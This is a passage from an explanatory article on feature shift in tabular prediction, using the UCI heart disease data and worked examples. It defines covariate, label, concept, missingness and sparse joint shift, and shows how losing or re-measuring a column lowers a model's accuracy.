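# Feature shift in supervised prediction: how it lowers accuracy and how robustness to it is measured

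## What does a prediction model assume about the data it meets after training?

In supervised learning, a program fits a mathematical function to past cases with known outcomes, then applies the function to new cases. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, and hospitals use it to estimate who has a disease. The predictions are only as reliable as the inputs, and inputs can change after training. For example, a clinic may stop performing a test, or a new device may record the same quantity on a different scale. Researchers call such a change between training and use a feature shift. It can lower a model's accuracy even when the model itself stays the same.

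Most of the direct research on feature shift concerns tabular data, in which each row describes one case and each column holds one kind of information. A feature is a column the model takes as input, and the target is the column it predicts. The task is called classification when the target is a category, such as ill or not ill, and regression when it is a number, such as a price.

### An example: predicting heart disease

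The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) holds records of heart patients from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach. Researchers often pool them with a fifth set, Statlog. *Explainable coronary artery disease prediction model based on AutoGluon from AutoML framework* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses such a pool, with 11 features and 918 patients after duplicates are removed. The target, which comes from an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries (angiography), is 1 if an artery has narrowed by more than half its diameter and 0 otherwise. By that definition, 508 patients were ill and 410 were not.

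The features differ in what a clinic needs to obtain them. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how much accuracy models lose when columns are missing, sorts the features into basic, electrocardiogram (ECG) and exercise-test groups. The grouping below is the same except that it moves the ST slope from the ECG group to the exercise-test group. UCI's documentation defines the slope as a measurement at peak exercise, so a clinic without an exercise test would lack it too.

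| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Basic | Age; sex; type of chest pain; resting blood pressure; serum cholesterol; fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl (yes or no); maximum heart rate |
| ECG | Resting ECG result (normal, or one of two kinds of abnormality) |
| Exercise test | Chest pain brought on by exercise (yes or no); "oldpeak", the depth in millimetres by which one stretch of the ECG trace, the ST segment, sinks during exercise; slope of the ST segment at peak exercise (up, flat or down) |

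Wang and colleagues used 70% of the patients as training data and held back the other 30% as test data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, until the predictions come close to the known targets. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes this as making an average loss small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(f(\mathbf{x}_i),\, y_i\big)$$

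Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ denotes the features of patient $i$, $y_i$ the target, $f$ the model, and $l$ a function that measures how bad a prediction is. A flexible model can make this average small just by memorising the training patients. The model is therefore judged by its score on held-out patients, whose targets were not used in training.

### One distribution, the same columns

A small loss on past patients is useful only if the loss on future patients is also small. The average loss over the training rows estimates the expected loss over the whole population, $\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)\sim p}[\,l(f(\mathbf{x}),y)\,]$, where $p(\mathbf{x},y)$ is the joint distribution of features and target, which gives the probability of each combination of measurements and diagnosis. The estimate is sound if the training rows and the future rows are drawn from the same $p$. Dive into Deep Learning treats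 this as the default assumption for a model that is trained once and then deployed.

For tables, part of the assumption is that new rows have the same columns as the training rows. This is so obvious that people seldom write it down, but Cheng and colleagues state it as $C^{train} = C^{test}$, where $C$ is the set of features. They call a setting a "closed environment" when both the columns and the distribution stay the same.

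The columns must also keep their meaning. The UCI Machine Learning Repository codes the ST slope as 1 for upsloping, 2 for flat and 3 for downsloping, while Wang and colleagues code them as 0, 1 and 2. A model trained on their table and then applied to UCI's original file would treat every patient with an upsloping ST segment as having a flat one. No error message would appear, since 1 is valid in both codings.

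Held-out data from the same collection cannot reveal when the assumption that later data will resemble the training data is false. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Testing on held-out samples from the same groups would have shown the same high accuracy, but testing on healthy and sick patients of similar age would not have.

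### Three scores and a baseline

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The two best single models that Wang and colleagues trained both reached 0.8768, or 242 correct predictions for 276 test patients.

Accuracy is calculated from yes-or-no predictions, which most classifiers make by comparing a score, such as a probability of 0.7, with a threshold. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, assesses the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of ill patients the model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags. The area equals the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs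 of an ill and a healthy patient, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Higher is better here too, with 1 meaning a perfect ordering and 0.5 being what random guessing would give.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can change differently from accuracy. If a change in the inputs lowered every patient's score by the same amount, ROC-AUC would stay the same, but accuracy at a fixed threshold could drop substantially.

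Regression calls for a different score. Root mean square error (RMSE) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for case $i$. It has the units of the target, and lower is better. A model that predicted maximum heart rate and missed by 10 beats per minute for one patient and by 30 for another would have an RMSE of 22.4, somewhat above the average miss of 20, since squaring gives large errors extra weight.

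To interpret these numbers, one needs to know what a model could score without looking at any feature. A model that gives every patient the same answer does best by choosing the most common class, and its accuracy is then that class's share of the patients. For the pooled heart data this is 508 out of 918, or 55.3%. Random guessing does no better, because a model that answers "ill" with probability $q$ is right with probability $0.553q + 0.447(1-q)$, which is largest when $q$ is 1. A constant answer has an ROC-AUC of 0.5 whatever the class shares. For RMSE, the best constant is the mean of the target, and the error is then the target's standard deviation, which is about 25 beats per minute for maximum heart rate in the pooled data.

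The baseline has to come from the test set itself. Wang and colleagues' figures for recall, the share of ill patients a model detects, imply that 172 of the 276 test patients were ill, so answering "ill" every time would have scored 62.3%. Their best single models scored 87.7%, about 25 points higher. Calculating the baseline from the whole pool would overstate this gap as 32 points.

The baseline varies much more between hospitals. *Performance discrepancy mitigation in heart disease prediction for multisensory inter-datasets* (Hasan, Sahid and colleagues, 2024) reports that 93.5% of patients were ill in the Swiss data, 74.5% in Long Beach and 36.1% in Hungary. A program that answered "ill" for everyone would be right 93.5% of the time in Switzerland but only 36.1% of the time in Hungary, where the best constant answer is "not ill", at about 64%. In Cleveland, 164 of 303 patients did not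 have the disease, according to a copy of UCI's documentation on Hugging Face, so the baseline is 54.1%.

### How a row becomes a prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. In linear regression, this sum is the prediction. Logistic regression, which is used for classification, passes the sum through an S-shaped function that returns a probability.

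A decision tree sends a row through a series of splits, such as oldpeak above or below 1 mm, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. Gradient-boosted trees add up the numbers from many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the usual implementations.

A multilayer perceptron is the most basic kind of neural network. It computes weighted sums of the features, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer of sums, repeating this until the output. Tabular transformers, such as FT-Transformer, represent each feature as a vector and use attention, which combines the vectors using weights computed from the vectors themselves.

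All of these need training on the dataset at hand, and *TabFM* (2026) contrasts this with the approach of tabular foundation models. A foundation model is already pretrained on many other prediction tasks. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that the user gives the model the labelled training rows as context, together with the new rows, and the network returns predictions in a single pass, with no training on the dataset. One such model, TabICL, condenses each row into a single vector before it uses information from the labelled rows to make predictions for the new ones.

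Tabular foundation models process the whole context for every prediction, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of context rows. Even so, they have changed the ranking of methods for tables. Cheng and colleagues still described boosted trees as the state of the art in 2025, but *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), which discusses the recent TabPFN-3 and TabFM, describes foundation models as frequently rivalling or surpassing them.

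A tabular LLM is a large language model adapted to predict from a row written as text, such as "age: 54, sex: male, resting blood pressure: 130". TabLLM fine-tunes a general language model on a few labelled examples in this form, whereas UniPredict trains on many datasets beforehand. Cheng and colleagues tested both only on classification, the one task these models can handle.

### Fixed columns and imputation

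Most of these models cannot compute an output from an incomplete row. A linear model trained on 11 features multiplies each one by a weight and adds the products, so if the feature oldpeak is missing, the sum cannot be computed. Each sum in the first layer of a multilayer perceptron has the same problem. An extra column causes less trouble because the software can drop it, and conventional models in effect ignore features that were absent from training.

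Some models can handle missing values. According to Cheng and colleagues, CatBoost treats a missing value as the lowest value of the feature, XGBoost and LightGBM send the row down the left branch of the split, and TabTransformer, another tabular transformer, has a separate category for missing values. A language model can take a shorter text that omits the missing feature. Foundation models are an intermediate case. They are pretrained on tables with different sets of columns, but in the set-up of *Thinking in Depth* (2026) the labelled rows and the new rows come from the same table, so the columns still match within any one prediction.

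The general remedy is imputation, which fills the gap with a plausible value from the training set. Mean imputation uses the column's average, and mode imputation, for categories, uses the most frequent value. If these values were calculated from all 918 patients, a patient who had not taken the exercise test would receive an oldpeak of 0.89 mm, a "no" for exercise-induced chest pain (the answer for 547 patients) and a flat ST slope (460 patients). Cheng and colleagues decided against filling gaps with zeros, reasoning that an arbitrary value would itself distort the distribution. For example, a resting blood pressure of 0 mmHg is impossible in a living patient.

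Imputation, or filling in missing values, is a common step in preparing data with scattered gaps. Some patients in the heart data have no cholesterol reading, so Wang and colleagues filled in the mean. Hasan and colleagues instead predicted missing values from the patient's other columns, using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. When an entire column is absent at test time, mean imputation fills every row with the same number. The prediction model can still run, but that column no longer helps it distinguish between patients.

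## What is a feature shift, and how does it differ from covariate, label and concept shift?

Researchers use the term "feature shift" for several kinds of change, including a missing column. Some use it when every column is still present but the values in one have changed. A result about one kind of change may not hold for another, so it helps to know which definition a study used.

### When the set of columns changes

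Research on changing columns is older than the name. *One-Pass Learning with Incremental and Decremental Features* (2016) deals with data that arrive one row at a time while some features vanish and others appear, and it cites earlier work on classifiers that cope with deleted or corrupted features. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that detects forest diseases from the signals of sensors among the trees. Some sensors stop when their batteries run out, and new ones go up. Zhou writes the features before and after as

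$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{X}^{de} \cup \mathcal{X}^{s}, \qquad \hat{\mathcal{X}} = \mathcal{X}^{s} \cup \mathcal{X}^{in}$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{de}$ holds the features that disappear, $\mathcal{X}^{s}$ those that survive and $\mathcal{X}^{in}$ the new ones. If nothing survives, the old model is generally useless for the new data, unless some rows contain both the old and the new features and so show how to translate between them.

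Cheng and colleagues call this kind of change "feature shift" and divide it into two types. In a feature decrement, some training features are missing at test time, $C^{test} \subsetneq C^{train}$, where $\subsetneq$ means that the left-hand set is part of the right-hand set and smaller than it. For example, a heart clinic that stopped recording the resting ECG result would have 10 of the 11 features. In a feature increment, the test data have features that the training data lacked, $C^{train} \subsetneq C^{test}$. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the same two definitions.

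Cheng and colleagues tested only decrements because extra columns generally don't harm a fixed model. Zhou treats increments as more important because that survey also covers models that keep learning after deployment, which can start to use a new sensor once labelled rows include its readings.

A table that loses one column and gains another fits neither of the two definitions, although Zhou's notation allows for it. TabFSBench, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, lists sensor replacement as a cause of feature shift in its introduction, but its formal section treats a new sensor with a different precision as a distribution shift because the number of features stays the same. In practice, a model can still make predictions after a distribution shift without any extra processing, though they may be worse, whereas after a decrement someone usually has to fill in the missing features first.

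### When the columns stay but their values change

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, apply the term to a column that no longer fits the others. Let $p$ be the distribution of the original data and $q$ that of the later data, and let $\mathbf{x}_{-j}$ stand for all features except feature $j$. Feature $j$ has shifted if

$$q(x_j \mid \mathbf{x}_{-j}) \neq p(x_j \mid \mathbf{x}_{-j})$$

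for at least some values of the other features. Their main concern is an attacker who takes over a sensor and replays its readings from the day before. Suppose that two neighbouring sensors each read 1 half of the time and always agree. After one of them starts replaying old data, each still reads 1 half of the time, so neither column looks odd by itself, but the two now agree only half of the time. Kulinski and colleagues developed statistical tests to find the altered column. Their definition does not involve a target, so a feature can shift in this sense without making any prediction worse.

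*Domain Adaptation for Time Series Under Feature and Label Shifts* (He, Queen and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature shift as a difference in $p(\mathbf{x})$ between two datasets that have the same $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$, which is the usual definition of covariate shift. The paper gives differences in sensor setup as a possible cause, but these can also change $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$, as the example of a changed unit below shows.

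The term has a wider meaning in federated learning, where several data holders, such as hospitals, train a joint model without sharing their data. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes both covariate shift and cases where $p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$ varies between data holders while $p(y)$ is the same. For example, two hospitals may treat a similar mix of cancers but use different scanners, so their images differ in intensity and contrast.

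A feature shift, defined broadly enough to cover all these uses, is a change between training and test in the set of available features, or in how some features are measured or distributed. "Decrement" and "increment" refer to changes in availability. For changes in measurement or distribution, one has to say what has changed about the values.

### Two ways to split the joint distribution

Covariate, label and concept shift are classifications of a different kind. They describe what happens to the relation between the features and the target, whichever column is responsible. One can write the joint distribution of features and target as a product in two ways:

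$$p(\mathbf{x}, y) = p(\mathbf{x})\,p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) = p(y)\,p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$$

Both products are always valid. In the heart data, $p(\mathbf{x})$ describes what kinds of patients come to the clinic, and $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ gives the risk of disease for a patient with measurements $\mathbf{x}$. In the other product, $p(y)$ is the share of patients who are ill, and $p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$ describes how the measurements are distributed among ill patients and among healthy ones.

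In a covariate shift, $p(\mathbf{x})$ changes but $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ stays the same. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an American online retailer that wanted to predict which customers would leave (churn). A marketing campaign caused a covariate shift by changing the mix of customers.

In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes but $p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$ stays the same. For instance, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming covariate shift when the features cause the target, and label shift when the target causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

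In a concept shift, $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ changes. At the same retailer, the relation between some kinds of customer behaviour and churn reversed. The definition of the target can also change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example.

An example with invented numbers shows the differences. Suppose a model has a single feature, an ECG flag that is 1 if the trace is abnormal and 0 otherwise. The flag is 1 for 40% of the training patients. The risk of illness is 0.8 for these patients and 0.2 for the others. The table compares the training data with three later datasets.

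| | P(flag = 1) | P(ill), flag 1 | P(ill), flag 0 | P(ill), all | P(flag = 1), ill | P(flag = 1), not ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Covariate shift | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Label shift | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Concept shift | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the covariate-shift row, more patients have abnormal traces, but a patient with an abnormal trace is as likely to be ill as before. In the label-shift row, more patients are ill, but an ill patient is as likely to have an abnormal trace as before. The concept-shift row could describe a clinic that raises its threshold for calling an artery diseased from 50% narrowing to 70%. The patients and their traces are the same, but fewer patients count as ill.

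The share of ill patients rises from 44% to 62% under both covariate shift and label shift, so a change in $p(y)$ alone does not show which of the two has occurred. Definitions of label shift also differ. He et al. define it only by a change in $p(y)$, which would include both rows. Zhou defines "prior probability shift", a common synonym for label shift, as a change in $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ fixed, which fits the covariate-shift row but not the label-shift row.

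The label-shift row also shows that $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ usually changes when $p(y)$ does. Among patients with a flag of 1, the risk rises from 0.80 to 0.89 because more people are ill. So if concept shift means any change in $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$, most label shifts are also concept shifts. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this overlap by requiring $p(\mathbf{x})$ to stay the same in a concept shift. A label shift leaves $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ unchanged if the features determine the target with certainty, and Dive into Deep Learning points out that covariate shift and label shift can then both hold at once. For example, if everyone with a flag of 1 were ill and no one else were, making illness more common would leave the risks at 1 and 0.

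### A dead sensor

Now suppose the ECG machine breaks and the software records a flag of 0 for every patient. Imputing the most frequent value would have the same result, since 60% of the training patients have a flag of 0.

Before the failure, 40 of every 100 patients have a flag of 1, and 32 of them are ill. The other 60 have a flag of 0, and 12 of them are ill. A model that predicts illness whenever the flag is 1 is right about 32 ill patients and 48 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 0.80. After the failure, it predicts "not ill" for everyone and is right only about the 56 healthy patients, so its accuracy falls to 0.56, the baseline for a constant answer.

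The patients themselves have not changed, so $p(y)$ is still 0.44 for illness. $p(\mathbf{x})$ has changed, because the share of flags equal to 1 has gone from 0.4 to 0. And $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ has changed as well. In the training data, a flag of 0 meant a risk of 12 in 60, or 0.20. Now the group with a recorded 0 contains everyone, so the risk is

$$P(\text{ill} \mid 0) = 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

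The failure is therefore not a covariate shift. It is also not a label shift, because the share of ill patients with a flag of 1 has dropped from 0.73 to 0.

The ratio of the new joint probability to the old one gives the same answer. According to *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023), this ratio depends only on the features under covariate shift and only on the class under label shift. Ill patients with a recorded 0 went from 12% of all patients to 44%, a ratio of 3.7, while healthy patients with a recorded 0 went from 48% to 56%, a ratio of 1.2. These two groups have the same feature value but different ratios, which rules out covariate shift. The ratio for ill patients with a recorded 1 is 0, so the ratio also differs within a class, which rules out label shift.

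By the broad definition, the dead sensor has caused a concept shift, even though heart disease and its diagnosis have not changed. Kulinski and colleagues list two forms of concept shift, also called concept drift. In the first, $p(\mathbf{x})$ stays constant and $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ changes; in the second, $p(y)$ stays constant and $p(\mathbf{x} \mid y)$ changes. The dead sensor fits the second form. Li and colleagues' definition of feature shift includes both this kind of change and covariate shift.

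The same reasoning works for a table with many columns. Let $v$ be the lost feature, $\mathbf{u}$ the remaining features and $c$ the value that the software fills in. In training, a row with the values $(\mathbf{u}, c)$ had the risk $p(y \mid \mathbf{u}, v = c)$. At test time, every row with the remaining values $\mathbf{u}$ looks like this, whatever the true $v$, so the risk is an average over all values of $v$:

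$$p(y \mid \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid \mathbf{u})\, p(y \mid \mathbf{u}, v)$$

If $v$ gave no information about $y$ beyond what $\mathbf{u}$ gave, the two expressions are equal and the loss of the column is a covariate shift. Otherwise, $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ changes, unless the patients who really had the value $c$ happened to have the average risk for their $\mathbf{u}$.

Mean imputation can come close to this exception in regression. Suppose the target is a linear function of $\mathbf{u}$ and $v$ plus noise, and $v$ is independent of $\mathbf{u}$. Filling in the mean of $v$ then leaves the expected target for each $\mathbf{u}$ unchanged. But $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ still changes, because rows with high and low values of $v$ now look alike and their targets spread more widely around that expectation.

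### Missingness shift

Often a column loses only some of its values. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, describe a regional American healthcare provider that tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19. Only 40.5% of them were recorded as vaccinated, whereas data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere without the provider being told. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump even if the patients stayed the same.

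Zhou and colleagues call this a missingness shift. The true features $X$ and the target have the same joint distribution before and after, but the process that hides values changes. They write the recorded features as

$$\widetilde{X} = X \odot \xi$$

where $\xi$ has a 1 for each value that the record keeps and a 0 for each value that it loses, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A lost value thus appears as 0. The dead sensor is the extreme case in which a column goes from no lost values to nothing but lost values. If only half of the ECG flags turned into zeros at random, the risk for a recorded 0 would be 0.35, between the old 0.20 and the 0.44 of a complete failure, and the accuracy would be 0.68.

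Zhou and colleagues show that missingness shift is neither covariate shift nor label shift when a lost value can't be distinguished from a true 0 in the data. It can be a covariate shift if the table also has a missingness indicator, a column that records whether the value is missing. Suppose that 10% of the training patients, chosen at random, had no ECG, and that their risk was 0.44, the average for all patients. If the ECG machine then breaks and every patient joins this group, the risk for a patient whose ECG is marked as missing is still 0.44. Only the size of the group has changed, so this is a covariate shift.

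The indicator helps only if some training rows are marked as missing. If every training patient had an ECG, a model cannot learn from the training data what risk to assign when the ECG is missing. The proof also assumes that whether a value is missing is either independent of the other features or depends only on features that are always recorded.

Medical tests often violate that second condition, because doctors decide whom to test. Suppose they order ECGs for the half of their patients who look unwell. Of these, 60% are ill, compared with 10% of the others, so 35% of all patients are ill. A model can learn to predict a lower risk when the ECG is missing. If the clinic then decides to test a random half instead, the risk among untested patients rises from 10% to 35%, although the patients are the same as before. The model still receives the indicator, but a missing ECG no longer predicts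 a lower risk.

Jeanselme and colleagues use the term "clinical presence shift" for when staff change which tests they record and when they record them. They assume that the patient population stays the same, and that the risk for a patient with given true measurements and a given testing history does too. If testing habits change, both the distribution of the recorded measurements and their relation to the outcome can change. They therefore describe the result as a combination of covariate and concept shift in the observed data.

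Their example uses 31,692 intensive-care patients and 21 laboratory tests from MIMIC-III, a database of patients from one American hospital. Patients who were admitted at a weekend and did well had fewer tests in their first 24 hours than similar patients admitted on weekdays. But patients admitted at weekends also have worse outcomes on average, so $p(y)$ differs too. To allow for this, Jeanselme and colleagues tested the weekday-trained and weekend-trained models on the same weekend patients.

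Developers can also cause a missingness shift. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) warns that one may arise when, to avoid gaps in the development data, they include measurements that will be unavailable once the model is in use. A model that uses the pattern of missing values to make predictions can be more accurate while the pattern lasts, but a change in the pattern may cancel the gain.

### A broken table and a changed unit

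The dead sensor and the intake form both change how a feature is recorded, but not the feature itself. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses $X$ for the actual features and $X^*$ for the recorded ones. Its example is a music streaming service that predicts churn from how active its users are. If users really become less active, more of them will leave. But recorded activity also falls if the software fails to match some users to their listening data and fills their activity counts with zeros, which doesn't change how many users leave. $P(Y \mid X)$ then stays the same while $P(Y \mid X^*)$ changes, so the failure looks like a concept shift.

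Leest and colleagues simulated both events and tried to estimate a classifier's F1 score without using the new outcomes. The F1 score combines the share of departing users that the model finds with the share of its churn predictions that are right. One of their methods, importance weighting, assumes a covariate shift and gives more weight to old labelled rows that resemble the new data. Its average error was 0.01 when users had really become less active, but 0.16 when faulty data showed zero activity for a random half of them. Assuming that the score had not changed gave errors of 0.12 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so when the data were faulty, wrongly assuming a covariate shift was worse than ignoring the shift.

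A change of measurement unit also affects only the recorded values. The heart data give oldpeak, the depth by which the ST segment sinks, in millimetres on the ECG trace. At the usual scale, 1 mm corresponds to 0.1 millivolts. If a new device reported millivolts, a depth of 2 mm would be recorded as 0.2. In the training data, a value of 0.2 belonged to patients whose segment had hardly sunk. With the new device, patients with a recorded 0.2 would have the risk of those with a true depth of 2 mm, so $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ would change if the depth is informative.

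Cheng and colleagues would classify this change of unit as a distribution shift, because the columns are the same. Kulinski and colleagues would call it a feature shift, because oldpeak no longer fits the other columns. The definition from He and colleagues would exclude it, even though they give a difference in sensor set-up as an example of a cause. Unlike a dead sensor, a new unit destroys no information, because multiplying the column by ten restores the old values and the old $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$.

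Sometimes the old and new values of a feature do not overlap. A cholesterol level of 200 mg/dl is about 5.2 in millimoles per litre, and nobody has a true level of 5.2 mg/dl. Training data recorded in mg/dl therefore contain no cases with such a value, so we cannot tell whether $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ has changed there. A model will still return a prediction, but without any similar training cases to base it on.

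### A hospital with older patients

A model may also move to a hospital that measures everything the same way but has older patients. If the table includes age, and patients with the same measurements have the same risk in both places, this is a covariate shift. Average cholesterol and blood pressure may change too, because they vary with age. But by Kulinski and colleagues' definition, only age has shifted if patients of the same age have the same mix of other measurements in both hospitals, because the comparison takes age into account.

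The type of shift depends on which features the table records. Suppose that age is not recorded, and that among patients with an abnormal ECG, 70% of the younger and 90% of the older ones are ill. If the two groups are equally large, the risk for a patient with an abnormal ECG is 80%. In a hospital where three quarters of these patients are older, it is 85%. Without age in the table to account for it, this difference between hospitals is a concept shift.

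Hospitals usually differ in more than one way. The share of ill patients is much higher in the Swiss heart data than in the Hungarian data. This could be because the hospitals received different kinds of patients, because patients with the same measurements had different risks at each hospital, or both.

### When the label and a few features shift together

Some changes affect the target and a feature jointly. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposed a definition for these cases. In its example, users of a churn model find two years later that more customers are leaving in some American states and fewer in others.

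Suppose that two states have equally many customers and that 20% of the customers in each leave during the training period. Later, 30% leave in the first state and 10% in the second. The overall churn rate is still 20%, and each state still has half the customers. But the risk of leaving now depends on the state, so $p(y \mid \mathbf{x})$ has changed and this is not a covariate shift. It is not a label shift either, because the share of departing customers who come from the first state has risen from 50% to 75%.

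Chen and colleagues call this a sparse joint shift if the other features keep their distribution among customers with the same state and the same outcome. In general, let $I$ be a set of at most $m$ features that shift together with the label, and $I^c$ the set of all other features. The condition is

$$q(\mathbf{x}_{I^c} \mid \mathbf{x}_I, y) = p(\mathbf{x}_{I^c} \mid \mathbf{x}_I, y)$$

Label shift is the special case in which $I$ is empty. The definition also includes sparse covariate shift, where the distribution of a few features changes but their relation to the label and to all other features stays the same. The hospital with older patients is an example, where $I$ contains only age.

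Restricting the shift to a few features makes it possible to learn about the new labels from unlabelled data. If features and labels could change in any way, nothing certain could be inferred about the new labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Under a sparse joint shift, the remaining features can help show how the labels have changed. For example, if customers tend to use the service less before they leave, low usage will become more common in the first state and less common in the second, which shows where churn has risen. Chen and colleagues prove that the new feature distribution determines the new joint distribution if the remaining features differ enough between the classes. This can fail when more than half of the features may shift, because there may then be no unshifted features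 left to compare.

A dead sensor affects only one column, yet it is generally not a sparse joint shift. Suppose that abnormal ECGs are more common at older ages, even among ill patients. In the training data, ill patients with a flag of 0 are then younger on average than all ill patients. After the failure, every ill patient has a recorded flag of 0, so the average age of ill patients with that flag rises. This changes the distribution of age given the flag and the diagnosis, which violates the condition. The condition would hold only if the lost feature had been independent of the other columns within each diagnosis.

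## Why does accuracy fall when features go missing or change?

When the ECG sensor in the earlier example failed, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.56. No other model could have done better, because the ECG flag was the only feature. Most tables have other columns, which often carry some of the same information. In such tables, a model can lose accuracy for two reasons. The missing column may have held information that no other column holds, and the model may use the remaining columns badly because it was trained on a complete table. Fitting a new model to the remaining columns would avoid the second loss, but it could not recover the missing information.

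### Two features and a linear model

A linear model with two features is enough to calculate both parts of the loss. Suppose that the target is

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standardised, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of both features. With plenty of training data, linear regression finds weights very close to $b_1$ and $b_2$. Its predictions then miss by $\varepsilon$ alone, so the mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE) is $\sigma^2$.

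If $x_1$ is missing at test time and the software fills in its mean, which is 0, the model predicts $b_2x_2$ and its error is $b_1x_1 + \varepsilon$. The MSE is therefore $b_1^2 + \sigma^2$, an increase of $b_1^2$, no matter how strongly the two features are correlated.

A model refitted on $x_2$ alone does better if $r$ is not 0. To see why, split $x_1$ into a part that follows $x_2$ and a remainder, $x_1 = r x_2 + u$. The remainder $u$ is uncorrelated with $x_2$ and has variance $1 - r^2$. Substituting this into the formula for $y$ gives

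$$y = (b_2 + r b_1)\,x_2 + b_1 u + \varepsilon$$

The refitted model gives $x_2$ the weight $b_2 + r b_1$ and misses by $b_1u + \varepsilon$, so its MSE is $\sigma^2 + b_1^2(1-r^2)$. The increase of $b_1^2$ under mean imputation thus has two parts:

$$b_1^2 = \underbrace{b_1^2(1-r^2)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{b_1^2r^2}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

With $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, the errors are as follows.

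| Correlation $r$ | MSE, both features | MSE, $x_1$ replaced by its mean | MSE, refitted on $x_2$ | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.8, almost two thirds of the increase in error is avoidable. The old model gives $x_2$ a weight of 1, which was right as long as $x_1$ also contributed to the prediction. Without $x_1$, the weight should be 1.8.

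*Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) derives the same correction for any number of features, assuming that they follow a joint normal distribution and that the target depends on them linearly. When the features in the set $m$ are missing, the best weights on the others change by

$$\Delta = \Sigma_{o,o}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{o,m}\,\theta_m$$

$o$ stands for the features that are still present, $\theta_m$ for the old weights of the missing ones, and the $\Sigma$ matrices contain the covariances within and between the two groups. Each missing feature's weight passes to the remaining features that help predict it. With two standardised features, $\Delta$ is $r b_1$.

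Using the old weights can even be worse than ignoring every feature. Suppose a sensor responds to both the quantity of interest and room temperature. Let $x_1$ be the sensor reading and $x_2$ the temperature, with $r = 0.8$, and let the target be $y = x_1 - 0.8x_2 + \varepsilon$, so that the model subtracts the effect of temperature from the reading. If the reading goes missing, the model still subtracts $0.8x_2$, even though there is no reading to correct. Its MSE rises from 1.00 to 2.00, while always predicting the mean of $y$ would give 1.36. A refitted model would give temperature a weight of $-0.8 + 0.8 = 0$.

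### Filling in the expected value

In the example with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, the old model can also reach an MSE of 1.36 without refitting if the software fills in the missing $x_1$ with its expected value given $x_2$, which is $0.8x_2$. The old model then predicts $0.8x_2 + x_2 = 1.8x_2$, the same as the refitted model.

This works because a linear model only multiplies the filled value by a weight. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) gives the general formula for the prediction with the smallest expected squared error when the target is linear in the complete features:

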